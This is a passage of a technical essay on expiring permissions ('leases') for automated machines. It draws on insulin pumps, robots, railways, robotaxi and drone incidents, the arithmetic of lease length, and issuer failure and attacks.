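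The lapse gives less protection when the temporary rate was a reduction. Suppose the sensor shows falling glucose, and the algorithm sets the rate to zero for 30 minutes. If the phone's battery then dies, the pump will return to 1 unit per hour when the 30 minutes end, even if glucose is still low. A robot would have the same problem if a temporary speed limit lapsed and it returned to full speed. When a restriction expires, the fallback has to be safe in the conditions that made the restriction necessary.

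Later versions of the algorithm can also give small extra doses immediately. A dose cannot expire once it is in the body, so the algorithm pairs it with a temporary rate of zero. If the pump loses contact, it first withholds some insulin to balance the dose it has already given. Starting the fallback before a failure makes sense for an action that nobody can undo.

*Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial of a phone app that used the OpenAPS algorithm. Of 97 children and adults, 44 used the automated system for 24 weeks, while 53 used a pump and a glucose sensor without automation. The automated group's time in the target glucose range rose from 61.2% to 71.2%, while the other group's fell from 57.7% to 54.5%.

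Neither group had a case of severe low blood sugar or dangerous acid build-up. That is reassuring, but 44 people over 24 weeks amount to only about 20 years of use. Even if each user had severe low blood sugar once every seven years on average, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no cases. Two people in the automated group withdrew because of connection problems. The trial compared automated delivery with manual control, and both groups could fall back on a programmed rate, so the results support the safety of the whole system but don't show how much the 30-minute limit contributed.

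### What years of use can show

Commercial use exposes systems to conditions that are hard to reproduce in a laboratory, such as ageing radios, hurried staff and customers who change settings. A design that constantly stopped machines for no good reason would be unlikely to last under these conditions. Long use is therefore good evidence that people can work with machines whose permission to act must be renewed.

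The long record of deployed systems may partly reflect how far engineers have relaxed the rules on expiry. Spot can run without its emergency-stop service, ROS 2 normally waits forever for a program that sends nothing, and ETCS does not react to lost contact by default. Some of these choices have good reasons, but each means that the record may include many machines that were not set to respond when messages stopped. The number of robots sold or kilometres travelled is then weak evidence about expiry.

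Even a machine with strict settings has other protection. Spot's users keep their distance, factories have fences, trains run on reserved track, and people with diabetes have alarms. If nobody gets hurt, any of these could be the reason. Tan and colleagues could separate the effect of their timers by running the same trials with and without leases, but a railway cannot safely remove a safety timer from half its trains to make the same comparison.

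Operators could get closer to an answer by recording each expiry, what the machine was doing at the time, whether the permission would otherwise have been withdrawn, and what happened next. This log would give the rate of spurious stops directly. It could also show cases where the machine stopped shortly before it would have reached a person or an obstacle. Judging what would have happened without the stop would still require a model or an expert's opinion.

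| System | Who grants permission | What renews it | How long it lasts | What happens at expiry | Operating evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot's lease | A service on the robot, to a client that claims it | Check-ins, by default every 2 s, or certain commands | A preset time that clients can change | Another client may take over; the robot need not stop | On sale by May 2020; no published analysis of lapses found |
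| Spot's walking commands | The client that holds the lease | A new command | Until the end time in the command | The commanded motion ends | The same robots |
| Spot's emergency-stop check-ins | Registered clients | A correct answer to the robot's challenge | A configured time, up to about 18 hours for the main client | The motors turn off | The same robots, but optional since release 3.3 |
| DDS liveliness | Nobody, since it only detects silence | The middleware or the sending program | A configured time, usually infinite by default in ROS 2 | The receiving program gets a notice | Part of ROS 2; use does not test authorisation |
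| PROFIsafe | A safety controller | Each fresh safety message | The watchdog time, often a fraction of a second | The device switches to safe values | In factories since around 2000; testers time the watchdog |
| ETCS Level 2 | The radio block centre | A new movement authority | To a point on the track, with optional timers | The train must stop at the end point; lost contact may trigger braking | Passenger service since the mid-2000s |
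| OpenAPS temporary rates | The algorithm, within the user's limits | A new temporary rate | Typically 30 minutes | The pump returns to its programmed rate | A 24-week randomised trial with 97 people |

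## Incident reports: when the slow layer, the link or the fallback failed

Operators rarely publish records of expired permissions, but when a failure happens in public, companies or regulators have to explain it. Three such failures between 2023 and 2026 involved driverless taxis, and a fourth, in 2019, involved a large drone. These machines may not have used leases, but they relied, as a lease does, on someone who answers in time, a link that carries the answer, and a fallback that leaves the machine somewhere safe.

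### San Francisco: too many requests at once

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened traffic lights across the city. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

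Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car can also ask remote staff for a "confirmation check" before it proceeds. *Waymo explains why its robotaxis got stuck during the SF blackout* (O'Kane, 2025) reports that staff use this check to confirm a choice the software has already made. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout, but requests spiked and staff fell behind. Some of the delays added to the congestion.

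Waymo's account doesn't give the number of requests, the number of staff or the length of the delays, but an example with invented numbers can show how such a queue forms. Suppose 20 people each need 15 seconds per answer, so together they can give 80 answers a minute. On a normal day, 40 requests arrive each minute, and almost every car gets an answer immediately. Random variation would almost never overload the staff, because at this rate it is typically only about six requests a minute.

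A power cut is different because it gives many cars the same reason to ask at the same time. If $\lambda$ requests arrive each minute and the staff can answer $\mu$, a request that arrives $t$ minutes into the surge has to wait

$$W = \left(\frac{\lambda}{\mu} - 1\right) t$$

minutes before anyone looks at it. With 120 requests a minute, 400 are waiting after ten minutes, and the next car waits five minutes for an answer that still takes 15 seconds to give. If the rate then falls back to 40, the staff need another ten minutes to clear the backlog.

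The order in which staff answer requests also matters. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have to free particular cars first. If they answer requests in order of arrival, they may give permission to a car that cannot move because the car in front is still waiting.

The authority failed here because approval came too late. Broader and longer permissions could have shortened the queue, while shorter ones would have lengthened it. For example, staff could have allowed each car to treat every dark signal in the district as a four-way stop for the next half hour. The number of requests would then have depended on the number of cars rather than the number of crossings. However, a mistake in such a permission would affect every crossing in the district.

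Waymo's own changes are broadly similar. The company says it introduced the checks out of caution when it operated on a smaller scale. It is now sending the whole fleet information about power cuts so that the cars can cross dark junctions "more decisively". During the outage, it also paused the service and directed the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. If a car pulled over and parked by itself whenever an answer took too long, it would at least wait at the roadside instead of in the junction.

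Lost connections may have contributed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog and does not mention the networks. It was able to direct its fleet to park, which suggests that many cars were still in contact. But an observer on the street could not tell whether a stopped car was waiting for an answer or unable to send its request.

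### Wuhan: about a hundred cars stop in traffic

Late on 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan and could not move. A traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* reports that Apollo Go had more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city, so the failure may not have affected all of them.

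The day after the event, police blamed a "system failure" and said the investigation was continuing. No official technical explanation appears to have followed, and the AI Incident Database's entity page for Baidu still lists the event only as a "reported system failure".

凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article published on the Chinese news site Phoenix 100 days after the halt, gives a more specific explanation. It says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimum-risk strategy" that made them stop where they were. The article does not identify a source for this.

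If it is correct, communication failed first, and the fallback then made matters worse by causing a spurious stop across the fleet. The cars stopped on main roads, including elevated ones. A driver travelling at 80 kilometres per hour who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 75 metres to stop. A stationary car just beyond a bend may not be visible from that far away.

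Police reported no injuries and said passengers could leave the cars safely, though some hesitated because of the traffic. Phoenix reports several rear-end collisions and passengers stuck for nearly two hours, with emergency buttons and on-screen calls that brought no effective help. *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (김, 2026), a South Korean newspaper article, also mentions collisions and emergency calls that failed in some cars. These reports are consistent with the police account, since a collision can damage cars without injuring anyone.

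A longer lease would have helped only if the connection had returned before the lease expired, and a shorter one would have stopped the cars sooner. The more promising change is a fallback that uses the car's own sensors to reach the roadside, as long as those sensors and the driving software still work. If the fault lay in the cars' own software, it could also have disabled this fallback, and the lease length would have made no difference. A separate design choice is whether a whole fleet's permissions should be able to expire at the same moment.

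Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service on 1 April, and Phoenix reported that it was still suspended on 9 July. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China also stopped authorising robotaxis for several months, then resumed by 23 July. A draft of a mandatory national standard was completed on 16 June. According to Phoenix, it would require the car's local system to control the situation itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, and would not allow it to leave the problem to remote staff.

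### Cruise: a fallback that dragged a pedestrian

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked but struck her at about 30 kilometres per hour, ran over her and stopped. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres.

Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. That investigation and *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), a safety researcher's study of the same material, make an unusually precise timeline possible.

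| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The car hits the pedestrian, and its software wrongly registers a side impact |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to the car's video and audio while it is still moving |
| 5.8 s | The software detects a mismatch between the wheels' rotation and begins another stop |
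| 8.8 s | The car comes to its final stop |

After a collision, the software either stopped the car on the spot or pulled it over. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but the software registered the pedestrian as being at the side of the car. Just before the impact, the laser scanners used to locate her detected only her raised leg. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to end up, but a map error made the software reject that position and look for another.

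Exponent found no broken hardware or software. The car had graded fallbacks for such failures. It would pull over after a moderate malfunction and stop in its lane after a total loss of its main driving system. These fallbacks could not respond to a wrong judgement by equipment that was working as designed. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion, and the resulting mismatch between the wheels finally triggered one of the fallbacks. Without that fallback, the car might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

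The link worked, but perception failed and the software then chose a harmful fallback. Changing the length of a lease would hardly have helped, because only a twentieth of a second passed between the stop and the new movement. The car would have stayed still if any detected collision ended its permission to move and it needed new permission to move again. NavGPT-3, described earlier, has such a rule after a protective stop.

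Koopman likewise recommends a short wait for remote assistance after a detected collision. Remote staff were connected within five seconds, so the car would have waited only briefly for their first assessment. They might still have misjudged the situation, because they first described the event as a minor collision. About eight minutes after the impact, emergency responders reached the car and asked the remote team to keep it in place.

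A stationary car can also block the road, and Koopman suggests that Cruise may have chosen quick pullovers partly because it had been severely criticized when its cars stopped in traffic. The pullover was supposed to bring the car to what the industry calls a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman notes that the term means only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and that the remaining risk need not be minimal. He argues that a car should not move until it has located every vulnerable person, including anyone who may be underneath it.

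California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. According to Cruise's summary of the order, one reason was that the company did not disclose the dragging when it met the regulator the morning after the crash. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise tried to show the full video at that meeting, but that connection problems probably kept officials from seeing it clearly and that nobody described the dragging in words. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible, though the dragging itself is undisputed.

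Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), submitted to the federal road safety regulator on 2 November, covered 950 driving systems. Cruise said its updated software would have kept the car stationary. It estimated that this fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles in total when the crash happened. If such collisions occurred once every 10 million miles, the chance of at least one by then would be about 39%, but if they occurred once every 100 million miles, it would be about 5%. The crash therefore fits the pessimistic end of the estimate better, although a single event isn't enough to determine the rate.

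Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In December 2024, General Motors announced it would stop funding the robotaxi business. S&P Global attributes that decision to the time and money it would have taken to expand in a competitive market.

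### Goodwood: a drone that kept its throttle setting

On 4 July 2019, a 95-kilogram racing drone was performing for about 200 guests at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England. Just over a minute after take-off, it levelled off in the middle of a turn and stopped responding to its pilot. A colleague operated the kill switch, which was supposed to cut the motors, but it had no effect. The drone climbed to about 8,000 feet (2,400 metres), into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. After about four and a half minutes, it fell into a field 40 metres from occupied houses, and nobody was hurt.

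The United Kingdom's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) reported in *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021) that the drone's control system responded to a lost signal by freezing the throttle and levelling the aircraft. The drone's behaviour matches this, but the accident summary *UAV, vicinity Goodwood West Sussex UK, 2019* notes that the investigators could not establish why the pilot lost control.

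The frozen throttle may also explain the climb. A drone leaning over in a turn needs more thrust than its weight to stay at the same height, about 15% more at a lean of 30°. If it then levels off with the same throttle setting, all of that thrust points upwards and the drone rises. The fallback was therefore unsafe even if it worked as designed.

The kill switch could not make up for this because it depended on a second radio link to carry a command, typed on a laptop, to the drone. The link was one-way, so the crew could not tell whether it was working until they needed it. The switch on the drone was also wired so that the flight controller kept its power if the switch lost its own. A flat battery or a loose wire would have disabled the emergency stop without affecting the flight.

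A local timer would have needed no message. The drone's permitted speed was 11 metres per second and its maximum height about 20 metres. If its motors stopped there, it would hit the ground about two seconds later and 22 metres further on. Between the display area and the guests' side of the site lay a buffer zone 45 metres wide, so the motors had to stop within

$$\frac{45 - 22}{11} \approx 2.1 \text{ seconds}$$

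of the drone's entering the zone. At the higher speed of 16.7 metres per second that the operator's own documents gave, only 0.7 seconds would have been available. The operator's written procedure for a lost signal was much slower. The pilot was to announce the loss, try to reconnect by moving closer or around obstacles, and only then order the kill switch.

A watchdog that cut the motors one second after the last valid command would have brought the drone down inside the buffer zone. Cutting the motors is normally a bad fallback for a drone, but here the site plan kept people out of the area where it would fall. Any one-second gap in the signal would also have destroyed the aircraft. A longer lease would only have delayed the response.

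The permission to fly also failed as a safeguard. The Civil Aviation Authority had issued an exemption for flights from 3 to 7 July, with limits on place, height and speed. The exemption resembled a lease with a scope and an end date, but the drone had no satellite positioning to enforce the boundary. The regulator had not inspected the drone, and the operator's safety documents contained several untrue statements. A test flight on 3 July had ended in a hard landing after a loss of power. The operator did not report it, and the regulator's staff learned of it only when they arrived at the aerodrome on the day of the accident. If somebody had been required to renew the exemption each morning, using evidence from the previous day's flights, it might have been stopped after the hard landing. After the crash, the regulator's staff told the operator that they would withdraw the exemption.

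### How far four cases can go

| Incident | What failed | A longer lease | A shorter lease | A different fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Authority, possibly also communication | Would probably have helped if it covered many crossings | Would have added requests | Waiting at the roadside would have helped |
| Wuhan | Unknown officially; communication and fallback in press accounts | Would have helped only in a short outage | Would have stopped cars sooner | Driving to the roadside might have helped |
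| Cruise | Perception, then fallback | No effect | No effect | Staying still would have prevented the dragging |
| Goodwood | Control, probably through lost communication; fallback; authority | Would have delayed the response | Would have helped if the drone enforced it | Cutting the motors locally would have helped |

Taken alone, the Wuhan halt suggests that a car should leave the road without waiting for anyone, while the Cruise collision suggests that it should not move until someone has looked. A designer can reconcile the two by having the car leave the road when it loses its connection but stay still after an impact. The car must then be able to tell the two events apart. Cruise's software did detect an impact, though it misjudged the location.

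The entries about leases are untested judgements about what would have happened. For example, a broader permission in San Francisco might have led to a collision at a dark junction. The four incidents were chosen because they were serious and public, so they cannot show how often such fallbacks work.

Waymo reports more than 100 million miles of fully autonomous driving, and Baidu more than 190 million kilometres without a safety driver, but neither figure measures how often a car lost its connection or started a fallback. The Wuhan fallback would look very unreliable if Apollo Go's cars had lost contact with the cloud only twice before the halt, but the halt would point to a rare combination of faults if they had lost contact 100,000 times and parked safely each time.

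## Choosing the length and scope of a lease

A short lease limits how long a machine can keep acting after its permission is withdrawn, while a long one keeps the machine working when the radio link drops a few renewals. The designer has to weigh how far the machine could travel without permission against how many spurious stops its operators will tolerate.

### A worked example

Suppose the fleet control sends a robot a renewal every 0.1 seconds, and each renewal takes up to 0.05 seconds to arrive. The link loses 5% of renewals, each independently of the others. The robot counts its lease from when the fleet control sent the last renewal that got through.

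With a 0.35-second lease, the robot can miss two renewals in a row. The third leaves after 0.3 seconds and arrives by 0.35 seconds at the latest. If the link loses that one too, the lease expires and the robot stops. A 0.55-second lease expires after five losses in a row. The expected number of spurious stops per hour is

$$\frac{3600}{P}\,(1-p)\,p^{\,n}$$

where $P$ is the time between renewals in seconds, $p$ is the chance of losing one, and $n$ is the number of losses in a row that ends the lease. The factor $1-p$ is there because every run of losses begins after a renewal that arrived. For three losses, the result is 36,000 × 0.95 × 0.05³, or about four stops an hour. For five losses, it is about one stop in 94 hours.

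If the fleet control loses contact just after sending a renewal, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels up to 0.53 metres before the 0.35-second lease expires, or up to 0.83 metres with the 0.55-second lease, not counting stopping distance. The longer lease adds 0.3 metres of travel but makes spurious stops 400 times rarer, so it is well worthwhile if the aisle has room.

A loss rate of 5% is pessimistic for a healthy link. *Optimizing ROS 2 Communication for Wireless Robotic Systems* (2025) found that Wi-Fi lost roughly 1 to 3% of messages and Ethernet lost none, and those messages were far larger than a renewal. If losses were independent and occurred at a rate of 1%, even the 0.35-second lease would fail only about once in 28 hours.

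A lease can also be too short to be useful, because delivery time and the allowance for clock error reduce the time the holder can use. Gray and Cheriton point out that if these leave no usable time, the lease is worse than none. The fleet control would have to keep the aisle reserved for a robot that never gets to use it.

Very short leases fail even on a wired network. In tests of *T-Lease*, leases shorter than 5 milliseconds expired about once every two seconds while the holder was still active. In a separate ten-minute test, leases stopped expiring wrongly only when they were 100 milliseconds long. Some of these failures happen because the computer is busy with other programs, so a better network would not prevent them all.

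### Why bursts of loss change the answer

The calculation assumes that each renewal is lost independently of the others. On a real radio link, a metal rack that blocks one message will often block the next. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effects of Network Quality of Service*, a study of remote surgery, Zhang, Roodabeh and Alemzadeh (2026) note that a burst of losses on a 4G or 5G network can last hundreds of milliseconds when the signal fades, the network is congested or the device switches to another mast. Such a burst could outlast either lease in the example.

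A simple model gives the link two states, a good one in which every message arrives and a bad one in which none does. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026) uses this model to simulate teams of robots. If the average loss is $p$ and the correlation between one message and the next is $\rho$, the chance that a loss follows a loss is

$$p_{BB} = \rho + (1-\rho)\,p$$

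The study sets $\rho$ to 0.8. With 5% average loss, the chance that one lost message is followed by another is then 81%, compared with 5% if losses were independent. The link enters the bad state about 342 times an hour, and an average burst causes five renewals to be lost. The table applies these figures to the example. Its longest lease was chosen to bring the rate back to about four stops an hour.

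| Lease | Losses in a row that end it | Spurious stops, independent losses | Spurious stops, bursts | Travel at 1.5 m/s before expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 s | 3 | 4 an hour | 224 an hour | 0.53 m |
| 0.55 s | 5 | 1 in 94 hours | 147 an hour | 0.83 m |
| 2.25 s | 22 | practically none | 4 an hour | 3.4 m |

Adding 0.2 seconds to the lease made stops 400 times rarer when losses were independent, but it removes only a third of them when losses are correlated. The average loss rate is also a poor guide to how often a robot will stop. With the same correlation, a link that loses 1% of its messages would stop a robot with a 0.35-second lease about 46 times an hour, far more than a link that loses 5% independently. An engineer therefore needs to measure how long the gaps last on the real link. The correlation of 0.8 is a simulation setting, and a particular warehouse could be much better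 or worse.

Sending each renewal twice helps less when losses come in bursts, because one burst can destroy both copies. *AgentComm-Bench* (2026) tested repeated messages on simulated agents that had to reach a series of waypoints. When 40% of messages were lost independently, agents that repeated their messages completed 86.1% of the waypoints, compared with 55.0% for agents that did not. The advantage shrank when losses came in bursts. A second radio link that fails at different times would help more than a second copy on the same link.

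### Limiting what the machine can do with the time

A robot on such a link could keep the 2.25-second lease if it drove more slowly. At 0.3 metres per second, it would travel at most 0.68 metres before the lease expired, less than a robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second under the 0.55-second lease. Narrowing the lease's scope to lower speeds allows a longer duration but makes deliveries slower.

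Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose a general rule of this kind for AI agents that use software tools. Each power gets a weight $w$, and no lease for it may last longer than

$$\ell_{\max} = \frac{L}{w}$$

With $L$ set to 60 minutes, an agent may hold permission to read a code repository (weight 1) for 60 minutes and permission to write to it (weight 3) for 20. The agent can also return a permission early. In a worked example by Parkinson and colleagues, an agent reads the code first, requests write access only after finding the fault, and returns it after six minutes. They chose the numbers for illustration and have not yet tested whether agents would behave this way.

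A robot's weights could be based on a physical quantity, such as its kinetic energy. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second has 25 times as much kinetic energy as it does at 0.3. If the rule allowed a lease of 2.25 seconds at the lower speed, it would allow only 0.09 seconds at the higher one. Renewals arrive every 0.1 seconds, so the lease would expire before each renewal. The rule would therefore prevent the robot from driving at the higher speed on this link, which may be right if people's safety depends on the lease.

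Permission can also end in stages. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) includes "narrow" and "pause" among the possible responses between allowing an action and refusing it. Suppose the robot slows to 0.3 metres per second after 0.35 seconds without a renewal and stops after 2.25 seconds. If it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it travels about 1.5 metres before the lease ends, compared with 3.4 metres at full speed. Staging makes a bad link safer to use, but with the bursts above, the robot would still stop about four times an hour and slow down about once every 16 seconds.

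A robot that resumes as soon as one message gets through may stop again moments later. The factory vehicles in *Integration of 5G and Industrial Digital Models* (2026) avoid this. Each vehicle stops when it has not received the other's position for a set time, and moves again only after messages have arrived at the expected rate for a further period.

### Keeping one outage from stopping a fleet

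*On the Accuracy and Precision of Moving Averages* (2024) points out that a temporary outage can slow or stop a whole fleet when its robots depend on one another's messages. In Wuhan, about a hundred robotaxis stopped in traffic one night. Staggering the leases' expiry times can limit the effect of an outage if the leases are long compared with the outage.

Suppose a hundred robots hold 60-second leases, and each starts requesting renewal when 10 seconds remain. A 15-second outage stops a robot only if it covers all 10 of those seconds, so the robot must have started requesting in the first 5 seconds of the outage. Each robot starts requesting once every 50 seconds, so if the starting times are evenly spread, the outage stops ten robots. If all the robots renew together, the outage has a one in ten chance of stopping all hundred and otherwise stops none.

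The average number of stopped robots is the same whether or not the leases are staggered, but ten stopped robots probably leave some aisles open, while a hundred may block them all. An outage of a minute or more stops every robot either way, but staggering spreads the stops over 50 seconds. Staggering half-second leases makes almost no difference, because a one-second outage outlasts all of them.

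The return of service needs to be staggered too. *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an October 2025 incident at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing company. A management system held a lease for each physical server and had to complete a check of the server's state every few minutes to keep the lease. When a database the checks relied on became unreachable, the leases expired gradually over more than two and a half hours. Customers' programs already running on the servers continued, but a server without a lease could not start new ones.

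The database came back at 2:25 a.m., and the management system tried to restore the leases across the whole fleet. There were so many that attempts timed out before they could finish, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this. They limited the incoming work and restarted some of the management computers, and by 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease again. The leases had expired gradually, but a backlog still formed when the outage ended. A robot fleet could avoid such a backlog if each robot waited a random time before its first request and longer after each failure.

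### The alternatives to a lease

A machine can rely on its own safety limits alone, with no outside permission to renew. An attacker then has no issuer to take over, and the machine never stops because a poor radio link lost a message. It can also respond to a hazard directly, as when a laser scanner detects a person stepping into the aisle, whereas word may not reach a supervisor for minutes. Local limits may well be enough for a fenced machine that does one job all day, because little outside the fence can change whether the job is acceptable.

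Local limits are not enough when permission depends on facts the machine cannot sense. In the excavator tests, a check of what the machine could physically do stopped none of the unauthorised motions. A lease should therefore add to local limits and never replace them.

Approving each command separately avoids relying on an old decision, so it suits rare, irreversible actions, provided the machine can wait safely. For example, a robot holding a flask over a drain can keep holding it until a person confirms that it should pour. Parkinson and colleagues reserve approval of each use, or an outright ban, for powers whose misuse cannot be undone, because even a short lease is long enough to misuse them once. The earlier timing calculations rule out approving each command inside a balance loop.

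Gray and Cheriton treat standing permission as a lease of infinite length and checking every time as a lease of zero length. In their model of file traffic, a 10-second lease cut the checking messages to about 10% of the number needed with a zero-length lease. Longer leases saved little more, so Gray and Cheriton saw no reason to accept their disadvantages.

The best argument for a standing permission is that it causes no spurious stops and can end sooner than a lease. *Context-aware Authorization in Highly Dynamic Environments* (2011) compares the two for access to computer services. A change may take the full length of a lease to take effect, and each renewal requires messages. An event-driven system sends messages only when something changes. At ten renewals a second, the robot in the example needs 36,000 messages an hour, while a supervisor may revoke its permission only once a day.

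Revocation works well while the connection holds. In tests of *Nexus*, withdrawing an AI agent's permission between two actions blocked the second action in all six cases. Six cases are too few to rule out rare failures, and a revocation message can still get lost. Standing permission therefore suits a machine with a very dependable link, or one for which an unnecessary stop is more dangerous than a few extra minutes of work.

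If the issuer can also revoke a lease, as in *Bodega*, the lease's length matters only when the issuer withdraws permission while the link is down. Suppose the issuer revokes permission once a day and the link is down 1% of the time. If these events are independent, they coincide about once every hundred days, which would justify a longer lease. But they may not be independent, since a fire could damage the network and also be the reason to stop the robots.

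### A forum discussion of separate execution permits

Installing software on a robot often gives it standing permission to act, since a program that can run can usually also move the machine. In the Open Robotics forum thread *Should robot software have execution authorization separate from deployment?*, a developer argues for separating installation from permission to act, because a release may still be running after someone has revoked its approval or changed the robot's configuration. He proposes short-lived permits and another check immediately before each command. He was promoting his own open-source program, RLSOK, and asked robot operators whether they already had such a layer.

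Another forum member replied but did not answer the question. This person could not tell from the website or the code what the program did, suspected that a language model had produced much of it, and linked to the community's rules on AI-assisted contributions. The developer agreed that the explanation was unclear and said he used AI tools but took responsibility for the result.

The developer later reported a test with simulated hardware in which replacing the approved motion controller with another changed the program's verdict from "would allow" to "would block". The program sent no commands to a robot, and he said that the result was not a claim about physical safety. The distinction between installing software and authorising it to act is sound, and the excavator study provides much better evidence for a check at dispatch. But nothing in the thread suggests that practitioners want a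 separate product for it.

### When renewal becomes a formality

If a program sends a renewal every 0.1 seconds without checking anything, the lease shows only that the program is running. The renewals would continue even if the supervisor had closed the aisle an hour ago. Designers are more tempted to renew this way when renewals add less network traffic. In *An Analytical Study of Opportunistic Lease Renewal*, Burns, Rees and Long (2001) analysed a method in which ordinary messages double as renewals. It allowed leases 50 times shorter when renewals were limited to 1% of network traffic, but an ordinary message need not involve any decision about permission.

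Even a renewal that carries no information is useful, because a machine that loses contact will stop when its lease expires. To catch other problems, renewal must depend on a condition that can fail. Google's lock service, described in *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems*, includes notices of changed files in its replies to renewal requests. The client must acknowledge these notices in its next request to keep its session. A robot's renewal could similarly require the current version of the closed-aisle list and a recent position. AWS's leases also depended on a check of each server's state, but that check failed when its database was unreachable.

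Asking a person to approve every renewal would probably make matters worse. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Many of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure does not prove carelessness, but someone who approves nearly every request may easily miss one that should be refused. It seems better for the supervisor to approve the afternoon's work once, with a fixed end time, and for software to renew short leases only within that approval.

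Parkinson and colleagues would also raise the price of repeated requests for extra powers and have the owner review any power that an agent keeps needing. The review is useful because it makes the owner occasionally decide on an extension that would otherwise be routine. The rising price would need care on a robot because refused requests also count towards it, so a robot that asks repeatedly because of a technical fault could look like one trying to gain too much power.

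### When the issuer fails or falls to an attacker

Machines that need leases depend on the server that issues them, so one broken server could stop a whole warehouse. The usual remedy is to share the job among several computers. *PaxosLease in Relativistic Inertial Frames* (2026) explains one method, in which a majority must agree to each lease. With five computers, the system can still issue leases if any two fail. Two machines cannot hold the same lease at once, because any two majorities share at least one computer, and that computer will not vote for both. Since the computers keep their promises only in memory, one that restarts must wait a set period before voting again.

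When several computers share the job of issuing leases, the system can survive the loss of one, but switching to another takes time. Chubby also runs on several computers, with one in charge. A sample covering a combined 700 days of operation at several installations recorded 61 outages. Most lasted 15 seconds or less, and 52 lasted under 30 seconds. These short outages had little effect on most of Google's applications. A Chubby lease normally lasts 12 seconds, and a client that has lost contact when its lease runs out suspends its work for up to 45 seconds before giving up. A robot with a half-second lease would have stopped in nearly all of these outages.

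A fleet could instead use two levels of lease. A controller in the warehouse would hold a one-minute lease from the central service and renew the robots' half-second leases. The robots would then keep working through most outages of the central service. However, if head office withdrew permission during an outage, they could continue for up to a minute. The local controller would also need a backup.

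More computers also mean more complicated software. *PaxosLease Revisited* found an error in Keyspace, a database that uses this method. The program reads the clock once to check that a lease is still valid and again to calculate how much time is left. If the lease expires between the two readings, the result should be slightly negative, but the program stores it in a format that can't represent negative numbers. The result becomes a number close to $2^{64}$, so the expired lease appears to have an enormous amount of time left. A gateway on the robot should therefore refuse any lease longer than a fixed maximum.

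The same principle limits what an attacker can do. Someone who controls the issuer can sign valid leases, and Parkinson and colleagues assume that their issuer is trustworthy. In Tallam's design, authority can only narrow as it passes from one party to the next. If the robot also enforces its own top speed and protective stops, and no lease can override them, an attacker with a stolen signing key can send it down the wrong aisle but can't make it exceed that speed or ignore those stops.

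An attacker who controls the machine's clock can prolong a lease without the issuer's involvement by slowing the clock. In *T-Lease*'s tests, such an attacker could slow the timer by about 40% with a good chance of going undetected. The system therefore makes the issuer's version of the lease twice as long as the holder's. For a 12-second lease, the fleet control would wait 24 seconds before giving the aisle to another robot.

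A cheap radio jammer can stop every robot that depends on lease renewals. If the robots had standing permissions instead, they would keep running, and the jammer would block any command to stop.
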